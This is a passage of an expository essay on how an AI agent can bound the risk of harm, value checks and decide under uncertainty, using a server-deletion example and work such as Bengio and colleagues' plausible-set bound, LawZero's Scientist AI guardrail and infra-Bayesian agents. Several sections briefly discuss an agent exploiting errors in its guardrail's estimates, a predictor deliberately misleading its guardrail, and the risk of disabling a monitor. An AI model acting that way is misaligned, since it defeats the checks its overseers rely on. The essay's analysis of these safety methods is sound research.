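For the three theories about the server, the products are 0.00009, 0.00008 and 0.004. The agent selects the third theory, and the bound is 0.2. But suppose more data cut the third theory's posterior to 0.0004 and raise the first's to 0.9196. The first theory now has the largest product and the bound drops to 0.0001, even though the second theory, with a posterior of 8%, predicts a risk ten times as high. If the second theory is true, the bound is wrong because the agent doesn't have enough data. The theorem guarantees that some amount of data is enough but doesn't specify the amount, so the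 agent can't tell whether it has enough.

### When the agent's actions shape its data

When an agent learns while it acts, the jobs it takes determine what it sees, so its observations don't come from a fixed source. The true theory may then never get the highest posterior, but its posterior is unlikely to fall far. Bengio and colleagues show that if the true theory has posterior P, 1/P never rises on average from one observation to the next. A positive quantity with this property has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior.

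For example, if the third theory is true and has a prior of 0.2, there is at least a 95% chance that its posterior never falls below 0.01.

One resulting bound is the largest product of posterior and harm, divided by δ times the prior of the true theory. With the same numbers, this gives 0.004 / (0.05 × 0.2) = 0.4. If the prior were 0.02 instead, the bound would be 4, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

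The better bound uses a set of plausible theories. The agent ranks the theories from the highest posterior to the lowest and keeps theory n if

P(n | data) ≥ α × [P(1 | data) + … + P(n | data)]

so a theory stays in if it has at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and every theory above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set predicts. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, the bound holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ.

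| α | Theories in the set | Harm bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | First | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | First and second | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | All three | 0.2 |

The third theory is included only if α is 0.02 or less, so lowering α from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the bound two-hundredfold. An agent that compares the bound with its break-even point then declines the job instead of running it.

To choose α, a designer has to assume a minimum prior for the true theory, since nobody knows which theory is true. If the true theory had a prior of 0.2, α = 0.01 would give a guarantee of about 95%, while α = 0.05 would give only about 75%. If its prior were 0.04, α = 0.05 would give no guarantee. If the designer assumes a minimum of one in a million and the owner wants the guarantee to fail less than 1% of the time, α must be below one in 100 million. Almost any theory that the agent has considered could then block an action.

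The bound also depends on how finely the theories are divided, a problem it shares with cutoffs on tiny probabilities. If the third theory were split into ten slightly different theories with a posterior of 0.002 each, all ten would drop out at α = 0.01, and the bound would fall from 0.2 to 0.001. The theorem still holds, because each of the ten would have a tenth of the prior, so the designer would need an α ten times smaller for the same guarantee.

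A guarantee like this may not hold at the stated rate among the actions an agent accepts. *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?* (2026) has a similar rule, under which an agent acts only if every causal model it has retained predicts a benefit. The rule limits the probability that the agent acts and causes harm, but not the probability of harm given that it acts. If the limit is 1% and the agent accepts 2% of the jobs it is offered, up to half of the jobs it accepts could be harmful. *CIVeX* (2026) applies much the same rule to language-model agents that use tools, and it has the same limitation. The 95% in Bengio and colleagues' bound is also a probability before any data are seen, so it doesn't mean that 95% of the accepted actions are within the bound.

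### When no theory is true

These bounds all assume that the agent gave the true theory some prior weight, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero. Bengio and colleagues show how badly inference can go otherwise, using a fair coin and an agent that considers only two theories, in which the coin is biased equally in opposite directions. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time under the first theory and 30% under the second. Each head then multiplies the odds on the first theory by 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same amount. Ten more heads than tails would be unremarkable in a hundred tosses, but would leave the agent almost 4,800 to 1 in favour of the first theory. As the tosses continue, the agent will become nearly certain of each theory in turn, infinitely often.

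In his 2024 essay *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio considers missing hypotheses the serious danger, whereas false ones mostly make the agent too careful. Missing hypotheses are also hard to find, because a system that samples theories from its own model will rarely sample one to which it wrongly assigns a low probability. He suggests including the theories in the scientific literature, so that the system would miss only what people have missed too. This should help with a known hazard like a failover server, but less with hazards that nobody has written about.

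Sometimes the true theory is in the set, but the data can't distinguish it from a false one. Suppose one theory defines harm as customers losing their records, and another defines it as the monitoring system reporting a loss. As long as the monitor works, the two fit the data equally well. If it breaks, the data will favour the wrong theory, because reports are all the agent sees. Bengio and colleagues point out that, with a small enough α, both theories will very probably stay in the set until the monitor fails. If disabling the monitor is harmful under the correct theory, the agent can then avoid disabling it even once.

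### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their bounds on a bandit problem with ten options, or "arms". The agent can see ten yes-or-no features of each arm. A hidden list determines which features count, and an arm's average reward is the number of those features it has. The actual rewards vary around this average. There are 1,024 possible lists, so the agent has 1,024 theories, which it initially treats as equally likely.

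If a reward is above a fixed limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The arms with the highest rewards are therefore the most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues designed the bandit this way to imitate a conflict between profit and safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and the agent picks arms partly at random while favouring those with higher expected rewards. A guardrail blocks every arm whose estimated probability of exploding is above a threshold C. If it blocks all ten arms, the episode ends.

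They ran 10,000 episodes and compared four guardrails at several values of C:

| Guardrail's estimate of harm | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Probability under the true theory, which a real agent wouldn't know | Almost no deaths when C is small enough, many at C = 0.1 |
| Average over the posterior | No deaths when C is small, frequent deaths when it is larger |
| Theory with the largest product of posterior and harm | Very cautious: few deaths, little reward |
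| Highest in the plausible set | α near 0: few deaths, little reward. α near 1: frequent deaths |

An agent that knows the risks perfectly is still unsafe if its threshold is too loose. If every action carried a risk of 0.1, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps would be 93%.

The plausible-set guardrail was too cautious to be useful when α was near 0, because it rejected almost every arm. With 1,024 equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee requires an α below 0.00005, so the settings with a meaningful guarantee are presumably useless. At moderate values of α, the guardrail did about as well as the average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse.

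This result is disappointing for the bound, but the experiment's setup favoured averaging. The hidden list was equally likely to be any of the 1,024, so the agent's prior was exactly right. The main reason to prefer a harm bound to an average is that the prior may be wrong, and this experiment doesn't test that.

Bengio and colleagues also checked how often the bound was at least as high as the true risk, using an agent that picked arms uniformly at random, with no guardrail and no explosions. With larger values of α, the bound was high enough far more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a true risk of 0.5, a large α usually made the bound too low. The good overall record came from the safer arms, where an underestimate matters less. Anyone testing a guardrail should therefore check its record on dangerous actions separately.

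Over-caution can also last, because an agent that blocks an action doesn't find out what it would have done. In the server example with α = 0.018, the third theory is in the set, so the agent declines to act. One harmless run would lower the theory's posterior from 0.02 to 0.016, enough to remove it from the set, but the agent never makes that run because it declines. The exploding bandit is less prone to this because its arms share features, so pulling a safe arm teaches the agent something about the others. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit over-caution and suggest a mentor as one remedy.

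A realistic agent would also have far too many theories to list. Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to estimate the posterior, but finding the plausible set is much harder. The estimates will have errors that an agent proposing actions might learn to exploit.

### The Scientist AI guardrail

In 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build a system called Scientist AI. Its core is a predictor that takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe how developers would train the predictor to approximate a Bayesian posterior on data that separate observed facts from records of what people said. Developers would never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers on the world.

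The predictor also serves as its own guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, it estimates the probability of a harmful event H if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. It then computes the rise in log-odds:

Δ = log [P(H | release) / (1 − P(H | release))] − log [P(H | withhold) / (1 − P(H | withhold))]

with a negative result counted as zero. If Δ reaches a set threshold, the system returns "noprediction" instead of the answer.

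LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of someone asking whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor gives the steps a 55% chance of working and estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the system withholds it. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, Δ would be about 3.7, so the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42.

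Because the guardrail compares odds, it is very sensitive to rare harms and less sensitive when harm is already likely. A rise from 0.01% to 0.42% also multiplies the odds by 42, so the guardrail treats it the same way as the rise from 1% to 30%. With a threshold of 0.5, it would release an answer that raises the chance of harm from 50% to 60%, but withhold one that raises it from one in a million to two in a million, unless both figures are below the small floor that the method uses to avoid infinite log-odds. For a catastrophe, many people would rather withhold the first answer and release the second, since the first adds far more expected harm.

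The guardrail also goes back to averaging, using the predictor's overall probability of harm rather than the highest figure from any plausible theory. A minority theory can still trigger it if the baseline risk is low. In the server example, the third theory raises the average risk from about 0.00017 to 0.0042. If declining carried a risk of 0.0001, Δ would be about 0.5 without that theory and 3.7 with it. But if the predictor gives the theory too little weight, the only remaining protection is the margin in the threshold.

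Bengio, Richardson and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is safe, and say that cases where it isn't need a separate analysis. The overfull disk would be one such case. They also acknowledge that many releases, each below the threshold, might add up to a large risk. In their safety argument, they assume that the total risk stays acceptable when the predictor matches the posterior perfectly.

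Their main theorem is about whether training will produce a dangerous predictor, which they define as one that would raise the log-odds of H by too much over its whole deployment, even with the guardrail in place. They group all possible predictors by their score on the training objective, and prove that

P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is a limit on how many times training can multiply that fraction. The proof takes a few lines, but showing that C and R are small is harder, and the paper gives only an informal argument for it. The argument concerns harms that require a predictor to make many coordinated errors, each of which wrongly classifies something as safe. In one example, a chatbot harms 100 people through 100 misjudged turns each. If 1% of predictors made any one of these errors,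 and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and if the errors shared a cause, the fraction would be far larger. Nobody can compute C or R directly. Testers could refute a low estimate of R by finding many dangerous predictors, but finding none wouldn't confirm it.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues also exclude from the theorem's scope honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, which are the kind that matter most for the deletion agent. The theorem measures safety against the posterior, which may itself underestimate a hazard for which there is little data. A predictor with no hidden aims could therefore give the failover theory a probability of 0.0001 because its logs contain no busy periods, and approve the deletion. This would take only one honest error rather than 10,000 coordinated ones.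 The theorem addresses the worry that an AI system would deliberately mislead its guardrail, but not the risk of mistakes made through ignorance.

Nobody has yet shown how well the guardrail works in practice. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems.

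### Knightian uncertainty

A posterior requires a prior, and sometimes the agent has no good grounds for choosing one. This is Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. Suppose the deletion job has its original payoffs, with a loss of 1,000, and the agent knows only that the probability of the server being live is between 0.0002 and 0.003. The expected utility of running the job is then between +0.80 and −2.00.

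The best-known rule for this situation dates from 1989. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, represent the agent's beliefs by a set C of probability distributions and score each act f by its lowest expected utility across the set:

J(f) = min over P in C of Σ P(s) × u(f(s))

where s runs over the possible states. The agent picks the act with the highest score. Running the job scores −2.00 and declining scores 0, so the agent declines. If the top of the range were below 0.001, it would run the job. Plain maximin would decline in both cases.

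An agent that follows this rule can have a reason to flip a coin. Suppose it has to wipe one of two servers, A and B, and knows only that exactly one of them is live. The probability that A is live could be anything from 0 to 1. Wiping A scores −1,000, because in the worst case A is certain to be the live one, and wiping B scores the same. But choosing by a fair coin has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −499.5 whichever server is live. Under expected utility theory, randomising is never better than the best available act. Gilboa and Schmeidler allow it to be better through a condition they call uncertainty aversion. They also weaken the independence condition so that it applies only when the agent mixes acts with one whose outcome is the same in every state.

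But an agent that flips the coin, like the CVaR agent, makes a plan that it later has reason to abandon. Once the coin has landed on A, wiping A scores −1,000 again, while another flip scores −499.5. An agent that reconsiders at this point will want to flip again, and may never wipe anything.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* compares this rule with a stricter one from the economist Truman Bewley. In Bewley's rule, one act is better than another only if it has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. For the range from 0.0002 to 0.003, running the job is better under some distributions and declining is better under others, so the rule ranks neither above the other and the agent needs a default. A guardrail that blocks an action unless it is safe under every plausible theory works the same way, with declining as the default.

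The weakness of both rules is that someone has to choose the set. The agent acts almost as it would under plain maximin if the set is wide, but a narrow set may leave out the true distribution. Maxmin also does not use evidence that some distributions in the set are more plausible than others. Bengio and colleagues' plausible set is a compromise, because they use the posterior to select the theories in it and take the bound from the most pessimistic one.

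### The infra-Bayesian agent

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, extends maxmin to agents that learn. It assumes that an agent can't hold a complete model of a world that contains itself and other systems just as complex, so its hypotheses will usually not include the truth. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working version for simple repeated choices.

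Their agent stores a set of evaluators. Each one consists of a probability distribution μ over histories, a scale λ and an offset b, and values a policy with return f at

λ × E_μ[f] + b

The agent scores each policy by the lowest value that any evaluator gives it, and picks the policy with the highest score. It averages over alternatives, as a Bayesian would, where it has grounds for a prior, and keeps them as separate evaluators where it doesn't.

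The offset is meant to prevent reversals like the one the coin caused. When an observation rules out some histories, a Bayesian agent drops them, but the infra-Bayesian agent adds the value it would have received in them to b, so that its later choices still fit its original plan. With only one evaluator, the method reduces to Bayesian updating, and Aryal and colleagues confirmed that the two agents then behave identically.

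In one experiment, an agent chooses between two arms. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile process resets these probabilities at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It would do this even if the first arm had paid better a hundred times in a row, because the process could be luring it into switching before lowering that arm's probability. The Bayesian agents in the comparison did worse in their worst case, but they were certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have picked the second arm.

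Their "trap bandit" is closer to the deletion problem. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the better arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The reported results are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is better, but none over whether the world is safe. Regret here is relative to a policy that knows the true world.

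| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 0.015 | 0.4 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with a correct prior. Thompson sampling, which adds randomness to the Bayesian agent's choices, barely helped the agent with the wrong prior, whose catastrophe rate was still 0.645.

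The Bayesian agent with the wrong prior fails because it gives a risky world only a 1% chance. At that chance, the trapped arm seems to be worth 0.7 − 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.6 per pull, twice as much as the other arm. Each pull without a catastrophe then slightly lowers the agent's estimate of the risk. An agent that kept pulling the trapped arm until its first catastrophe would have a 63% chance of one within 100 pulls, close to the 65% that Aryal and colleagues report.

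But the prior has to be very wrong for this to happen. With the same figures, the trapped arm is attractive only if the agent gives a risky world a probability below about 4%. A Bayesian agent that put this probability at 50%, or even 10%, would at first avoid the arm in either kind of world, provided it knew which arm was better. So the result shows the danger of confidently assuming safety more than a general advantage of infra-Bayesian methods.

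The infra-Bayesian agent's caution lowers its reward when most worlds are safe. It works out which arm is better and then avoids it, because that arm would be the trapped one in a risky world. Its median regret of 39.6 amounts to pulling the worse arm 99 times out of 100. It has no catastrophes, compared with a rate of 0.015 for the Bayesian agent. At a loss of 1,000 each, those catastrophes would add about 15 to the average loss per run, so the caution isn't worthwhile here. It would be if the true loss per catastrophe were several times larger than the figure the agent was given.

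Aryal and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept, limited to a finite number of outcomes, small sets of hypotheses and choices that don't affect later situations. The agent's regret can also grow in proportion to the number of steps, as it does in the safe worlds. More importantly, the trap bandit doesn't test the problem that infra-Bayesianism is meant to solve, because the true world was always among the agents' hypotheses. The unlucky Bayesian agent merely gave it too little weight. If the trap had been on the worse arm, which none of the hypotheses allowed for, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution would have led it to choose that arm.

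## Working out whether information is worth its cost

All of these rules take the agent's evidence as fixed. Often the agent could get more evidence before it chooses, but only by giving something up, so it has to work out how much the evidence is worth. In the original deletion job, there is a 0.002 probability that the server is live, and a loss of 1,000 if the agent wipes a live server. Suppose the agent trusts these figures and maximises expected utility.

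### Perfect and imperfect checks

The value of information is the expected utility of choosing after seeing the evidence, minus the expected utility of choosing now. A check that never errs would show a test copy with probability 0.998, and the agent would run the job and gain 1. With probability 0.002 it would show the live server, and the agent would decline and gain 0. The expected utility with the check is therefore 0.998. Without the check, the agent declines and gains 0, so perfect information is worth 0.998.

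Howard (1966) calls a source of perfect information a clairvoyant. No real check can be worth more than a clairvoyant would be, and Howard compares this limit to the Carnot engine, the ideal against which engineers measure real engines. The deletion agent can refuse any check that costs 1, however accurate it is, because even perfect information would be worth no more than that.

Suppose a real check catches 99% of live servers and wrongly flags 5% of test copies. The standard way to value it comes from Raiffa (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, a book written with Robert Schlaifer. For each possible result, the agent works out its posterior and the act it would then choose. It weights the expected utility of each of those acts by the probability of the result, and compares the total with choosing now:

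VOI = Σ P(e) × max EU(A | e) − max EU(A)

where each maximum is over the available acts A.

| Result | Probability of result | Probability of live afterwards | Best act | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.948 | 0.00002 | Run | +0.979 |
| Flag | 0.052 | 0.038 | Decline | 0 |

The check is worth 0.948 × 0.979 + 0.052 × 0 − 0 = 0.928. It costs 0.05, so the agent should make it and can expect a net gain of 0.878.

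Subtracting the cost at the end is valid only if the cost and the payoffs are in the same unit and utility is linear in that unit. Raiffa and Schlaifer give the example of a clinic director who measures everything in patients cured, including the harm to patients who do worse because they took part in the trial. For an owner close to ruin, a fee could change how much every other outcome matters, so the agent has to include it in the payoffs before computing utilities.

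A check can also raise the chance of catastrophe. An agent that always declines never wipes a live server, but one that relies on this check does so with probability 0.002 × 0.01, or one in 50,000, per job. Over 1,000 jobs on separate servers, the chance of wiping at least one live server is about 2%. An owner who had capped that risk at 1% for the whole run would have to reject the check, even though it is worth 0.928 per job.

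### How sure the agent already is

When the probability of harm p is below the break-even point of about 0.001, the agent would run the job without looking, and perfect information saves it an expected loss of 1,000p. Above that point it would decline, and perfect information recovers an expected gain of 1 − p. Information is therefore worth most when the agent is close to indifferent. Repeating the calculation for the imperfect check, at a cost of 0.05, gives the width of the middle range in which the agent should look first:

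| Probability that the server is live | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.0001 | Run without checking |
| About 0.0001 to 0.082 | Check, then follow the result |
| Above about 0.082 | Decline without checking |

When the agent noticed the word "test" in the server's name, its probability that the server was live fell to 0.00021, and running the job had an expected utility of +0.79. Checking first would still add about 0.16 to the expected utility, before subtracting the cost of the check, provided the check's errors are unrelated to how people name servers. So the agent should check even though running the job already looks good.

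A serious weakness of this method is that the agent values information using its own probabilities. Suppose it wrongly gives "live" a probability of 0.00001. Perfect information then seems to be worth only 0.01, so the agent skips a check costing 0.05 and runs a job whose true expected utility is −1.002. Overconfidence therefore makes the check seem least worthwhile when the agent needs it most. Calculating more carefully from the same probabilities doesn't help, but a harm bound that includes less likely theories gives some protection.

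The value of information also depends on how firmly an agent holds its odds. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe someone who would bet 3 to 1 that the Democrats will get more than half the vote, then sees a reliable poll of 100 voters with only 45 for the Democrats. Under one prior that fits these odds, the Democrats are still favourites at 6 to 4 after the poll. Under another, the odds become 3 to 1 against them. The poll result would therefore change an even-money bet only under the second prior. Raiffa and Schlaifer recommend testing a prior on imagined evidence before relying on it.

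### Information about more than one thing

Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. Its cost of doing the work is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. If the company bids less than its rivals, it wins the contract and its profit is its bid minus its cost. With no further information, the best bid is 5/4, which gives an expected profit of 27/96.

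| What the company learns first | Expected profit | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27/96 | – |
| Its own cost | 28/96 | 1/96 |
| The lowest rival bid | 54/96 | 27/96 |
| Both | 56/96 | 29/96 |

Learning the rival bid is worth 27 times as much as learning the company's own cost, although the bid is only twice as uncertain. The company can act on the rival bid directly by bidding just below it, whereas knowing its own cost only helps it adjust its bid a little. This is a good reason not to investigate something just because it is the most uncertain. The deletion agent might have no idea how old a server is and still gain nothing from finding out.

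Learning both its own cost and the rival bid is worth 29/96 to the company, slightly more than 28/96, the sum of their separate values. If the company knows only its cost, it can avoid losing money on a contract, but it has to guess how high it can bid and still win. Knowing only the rival bid lets it win at the highest possible price, but the work may cost more than that. With both facts, it wins every profitable contract at the highest possible price and avoids the rest. In other problems, two pieces of information are worth less together than the sum of their separate values, for instance when two checks would reveal the same thing.

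### Checks that are worthless alone

The gap can be much larger than 1/96. Suppose the deletion agent's only check catches just 50% of live servers, and still wrongly flags 5% of test copies. After a clean result, the probability that the server is live is

0.002 × 0.50 / (0.002 × 0.50 + 0.998 × 0.95) ≈ 0.00105

which is just above the break-even point. The agent would decline after a clean result, and it would certainly decline after a flag. Since no result would change its choice, the check is worth nothing.

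Now suppose the agent can make two such checks, and that their errors are independent once the server's true status is fixed. Both are clean for 0.95² of test copies and 0.50² of live servers, so running the job only after two clean results is worth

0.998 × 0.9025 − 0.002 × 0.25 × 1,000 ≈ 0.40

before costs. An agent that looks only one step ahead never discovers this. It prices the next check at zero, sees that it costs 0.05, and declines.

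The agent doesn't have to pay for both checks in advance either, because it can wait for the first result before deciding on the second. If it declines at the first flag and otherwise runs the job after a set number of clean results, it does best with four:

| Clean results required | Value before costs | Value after costs of 0.05 per check |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then decline anyway | 0 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
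| 3 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.48 |

Sequential testing means deciding after each observation whether to make another. The statistician Abraham Wald developed its theory in the 1940s. Wald's test compares how probable the results so far are under two hypotheses, and stops when the ratio of those probabilities passes an upper or lower limit. In the deletion job, each clean result multiplies the odds of "live" by 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53, and each flag multiplies them by 10. If the agent can make as many independent checks as it wants, its best policy is to run the job once the probability of "live" falls below about 0.00014, decline once it rises above about one third, and keep checking in between.

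That policy is worth about 0.59 after costs. The agent runs the job after five clean results in a row and gives up after three flags in a row. It doesn't give up after one flag, because a flag is often a false alarm and a series of clean results can outweigh it. The high upper limit is less alarming than it looks because the agent is only checking again at that point, not running the job.

The general rule is to stop when another check would cost more than it could add, including what it could add by making later checks worthwhile. Working this out exactly can take a lot of computation when there are many kinds of check, so it is tempting to look only one step ahead. Another option is to value information even before it would change the agent's choice, as information-directed sampling does in bandit problems.

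These figures depend mainly on the checks being independent. If the check misses live servers because it reads an out-of-date inventory, repeating it will give the same wrong answer. The probability of "live" then stays at 0.00105 even after a hundred clean results, but an agent that treated those results as independent would become far too confident that the job was safe and run it.

### Why free evidence can't hurt an ideal Bayesian

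In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that looking at free evidence before choosing never lowers the expected utility of an agent that updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility. Frank Ramsey had proved a version of this in the 1920s, in a note later published as Ramsey (1990). *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) points to another neglected forerunner, a paper Hosiasson published in 1931.

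The proof is easy to follow with the numbers from the 99% check. Each entry below is the expected utility of an act after a given result, multiplied by the probability of that result:

| | Run | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | +0.928 | 0 |
| Flag | −1.930 | 0 |
| Total | −1.002 | 0 |

An agent that chooses now has to pick one column and take its total, so the best it can do is 0. An agent that looks first can pick the best entry in each row, which gives 0.928 + 0. Picking row by row can never give less than the best column, because the agent could always pick that column's entry in every row. In symbols, if g(k, j) is the entry for result k and act j,

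Σ_k max_j g(k, j) ≥ max_j Σ_k g(k, j)

Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that the two sides differ only in the order of adding and maximising. They are equal when the same act is best after every result, as with a single 50% check. Otherwise, looking is strictly better.

Free evidence can still mislead the agent in a particular case. If a live server happens to pass the check, it will lose its records, and the agent would have been better off not checking. The theorem applies to the average over everything the agent might see, weighted by the agent's own probabilities.

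Skyrms also lists the proof's assumptions. One is that observing something doesn't change it. Lighting a match to test whether it is dry violates this assumption, because the test uses up the match. So does checking a standby server by logging in, if the login brings the server into service. Another assumption is that the agent is certain it will update correctly and then choose the best act.

The theorem fails in evidential decision theory, which scores an act by how good the news of choosing it would be. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone, and an open box beside it holds $1,000. An evidential decision theorist would refuse an offer to look inside the closed box before choosing, because after looking they would take both boxes whatever they saw, and taking both is evidence that the million isn't there.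 Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* also uses a Newcomb case. This problem doesn't arise for the deletion job, because running the job isn't evidence about whether the server is live.

### Comparing two checks

In the early 1950s, David Blackwell proved that every expected utility maximiser, in every decision, will value check A at least as highly as check B if and only if someone could produce B's results by adding random noise to A's.

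For example, someone who had only the 99% check could imitate the 50% check by randomly passing on about half of its flags and turning 2.6% of its clean results into flags. The imitation would catch 50% of live servers and flag 5% of test copies. So nobody should pay more for the 50% check than for the 99% check, whatever they intend to do with the result.

Most pairs of checks have no such ranking. For example, a second check might catch only 90% of live servers but wrongly flag just 0.1% of test copies. In the deletion job, the 99% check is worth 0.93 and the second check 0.80. If backups cut the loss from 1,000 to 100, the agent would run the job even if no check were available, and the 99% check is then worth less than the second, 0.15 against 0.18. The larger the loss, the more missed live servers matter relative to false alarms. So an agent can't tell from a vendor's single accuracy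 score which check to buy for a potentially catastrophic job.

### When an agent should refuse free evidence

Wheeler describes the Bayesian lore that rational people never turn down free information and that any apparent exception involves a hidden cost of learning. Three kinds of agent pose problems for this view.

One is Buchak's risk-weighted agent. Take r(p) = p² and a free check that catches 88% of live servers but flags half of all test copies. After a clean result, the probability of "live" is 0.00048 and running the job scores +0.04, so the agent would run it. But before looking, the agent sees a 0.024% chance of losing 1,000, a 49.9% chance of gaining 1, and otherwise 0. That prospect scores

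−1,000 + 0.99976² × 1,000 + 0.499² × 1 ≈ −0.23

Declining without looking scores 0, so the agent refuses the check. An expected utility maximiser would value the same check at +0.26.

This happens because the agent gives a gain of 1 only a quarter of its full weight when the chance of getting it is one half. After a clean result, the gain is almost certain and counts nearly in full. The agent foresees that it will then make a choice it disapproves of now. The problem extends beyond Buchak's theory. *Non-Ideal Decision Theory* (Neth 2023) cites Peter Wakker's result that agents who violate the independence condition will sometimes reject free information. Wakker takes this to show that such violations are irrational.

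For an agent with a set of probabilities, every possible result of a test can leave it less sure. Suppose the agent knows the server is live with probability 0.0005, so running the job scores +0.4995. A free tool reports whether the server's true status matches its label in an old inventory, but doesn't show the label. The agent knows the label is unrelated to the server's status, and has no idea how likely the label is to be "live".

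A match means the server is live if the label is certain to say "live", and a test copy if the label is certain to say "test". A mismatch means the opposite in each case. So after either report, the agent's range for "live" stretches from 0 to 1, an effect philosophers call dilation, and under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule the agent declines. It can see in advance that it should expect to lose 0.4995 by looking, so it prefers not to look.

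Neth's own exception is an ordinary expected utility maximiser that isn't certain how it will react to evidence. Ann can decline to bet or bet on the second of two tosses of a fair coin, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong. She should decline, because the bet loses $0.50 on average. But if she sees the first toss, there is a probability ε that she will commit the gambler's fallacy, become 90% sure that the second toss will land the other way, and bet. Seeing the first toss is therefore worth −$ε/2 to her.

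In that case the evidence was irrelevant to begin with, so Neth adds one in which it would help. The coin has an unknown bias, and Ann thinks that the second toss will match the first with probability 2/3. She can bet $1 at even odds, or make a reckless bet that wins $2 or loses $10. If she reacts properly, seeing the first toss lets her make the modest bet, worth 1/3. If she overreacts, she makes the reckless one, worth −2. She should refuse to look if the chance of overreacting is above 1/7. (Neth has her become 90% sure when she overreacts, but at exactly 90% the two bets tie, so the example needs a slightly higher figure.)

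Even if Ann always reasons perfectly, it is enough that she isn't certain of it. Neth argues that she shouldn't be certain, since people have plenty of evidence that they misjudge probabilities. Neth proves that for any agent with such doubts, there is some decision in which free evidence has negative value, if the agent's mistakes are unrelated to which act is best and there are outcomes at every level of utility. Under the same assumption about mistakes, these doubts never make information more valuable. Such doubts could explain why teachers grade papers without names, and why some people avoid medical tests that might lead them into unnecessary treatment.

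In the deletion job, suppose the agent has probability ε of dismissing a flag and running the job anyway. The 99% check is then worth 0.928 − 1.930ε, which is negative if ε is above 0.48. An agent that ignored half of its flags would therefore do better to decline the job without checking. But if the agent has only modest doubts that it will heed a flag, the check keeps most of its value, so Neth's theorem is a weak reason to skip checks in general.

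Neth thinks these cases weaken the common objection that Buchak's theory recommends refusing evidence, because expected utility theory recommends it too. That seems only partly right. Ann refuses because she might make a mistake, whereas the risk-weighted agent refuses even when it is sure it will follow its own theory perfectly.

All three agents would still accept the evidence if they could bind themselves to a response beforehand, since they could always bind themselves to ignore it. Good's proof depends on the agent being able to choose the same action whatever the evidence turns out to be, and these agents can't rely on themselves to do that. People find it hard to bind themselves this way, but the owner of a software agent can often write the response into the program, for example by making any flag stop the job.

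### Waiting before an irreversible act

Sometimes information arrives without anyone having to look for it, and the only price is delay. Suppose an irreversible act gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 40 with probability 0.1. Acting now has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. If the agent waits one period, it will learn which outcome it would get, and will act only if the news is good. If payoffs count for 0.9 as much after the delay, waiting is worth

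0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0) = 8.1

An agent that followed the usual rule of going ahead with any project whose expected value is positive would therefore lose 3.1 on average. This loss doesn't depend on the agent disliking risk, because the agent is only comparing averages.

With p for the probability of harm, g for the gain, L for the loss and δ for the discount factor, waiting beats acting now when

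pL > (1 − δ)(1 − p)g

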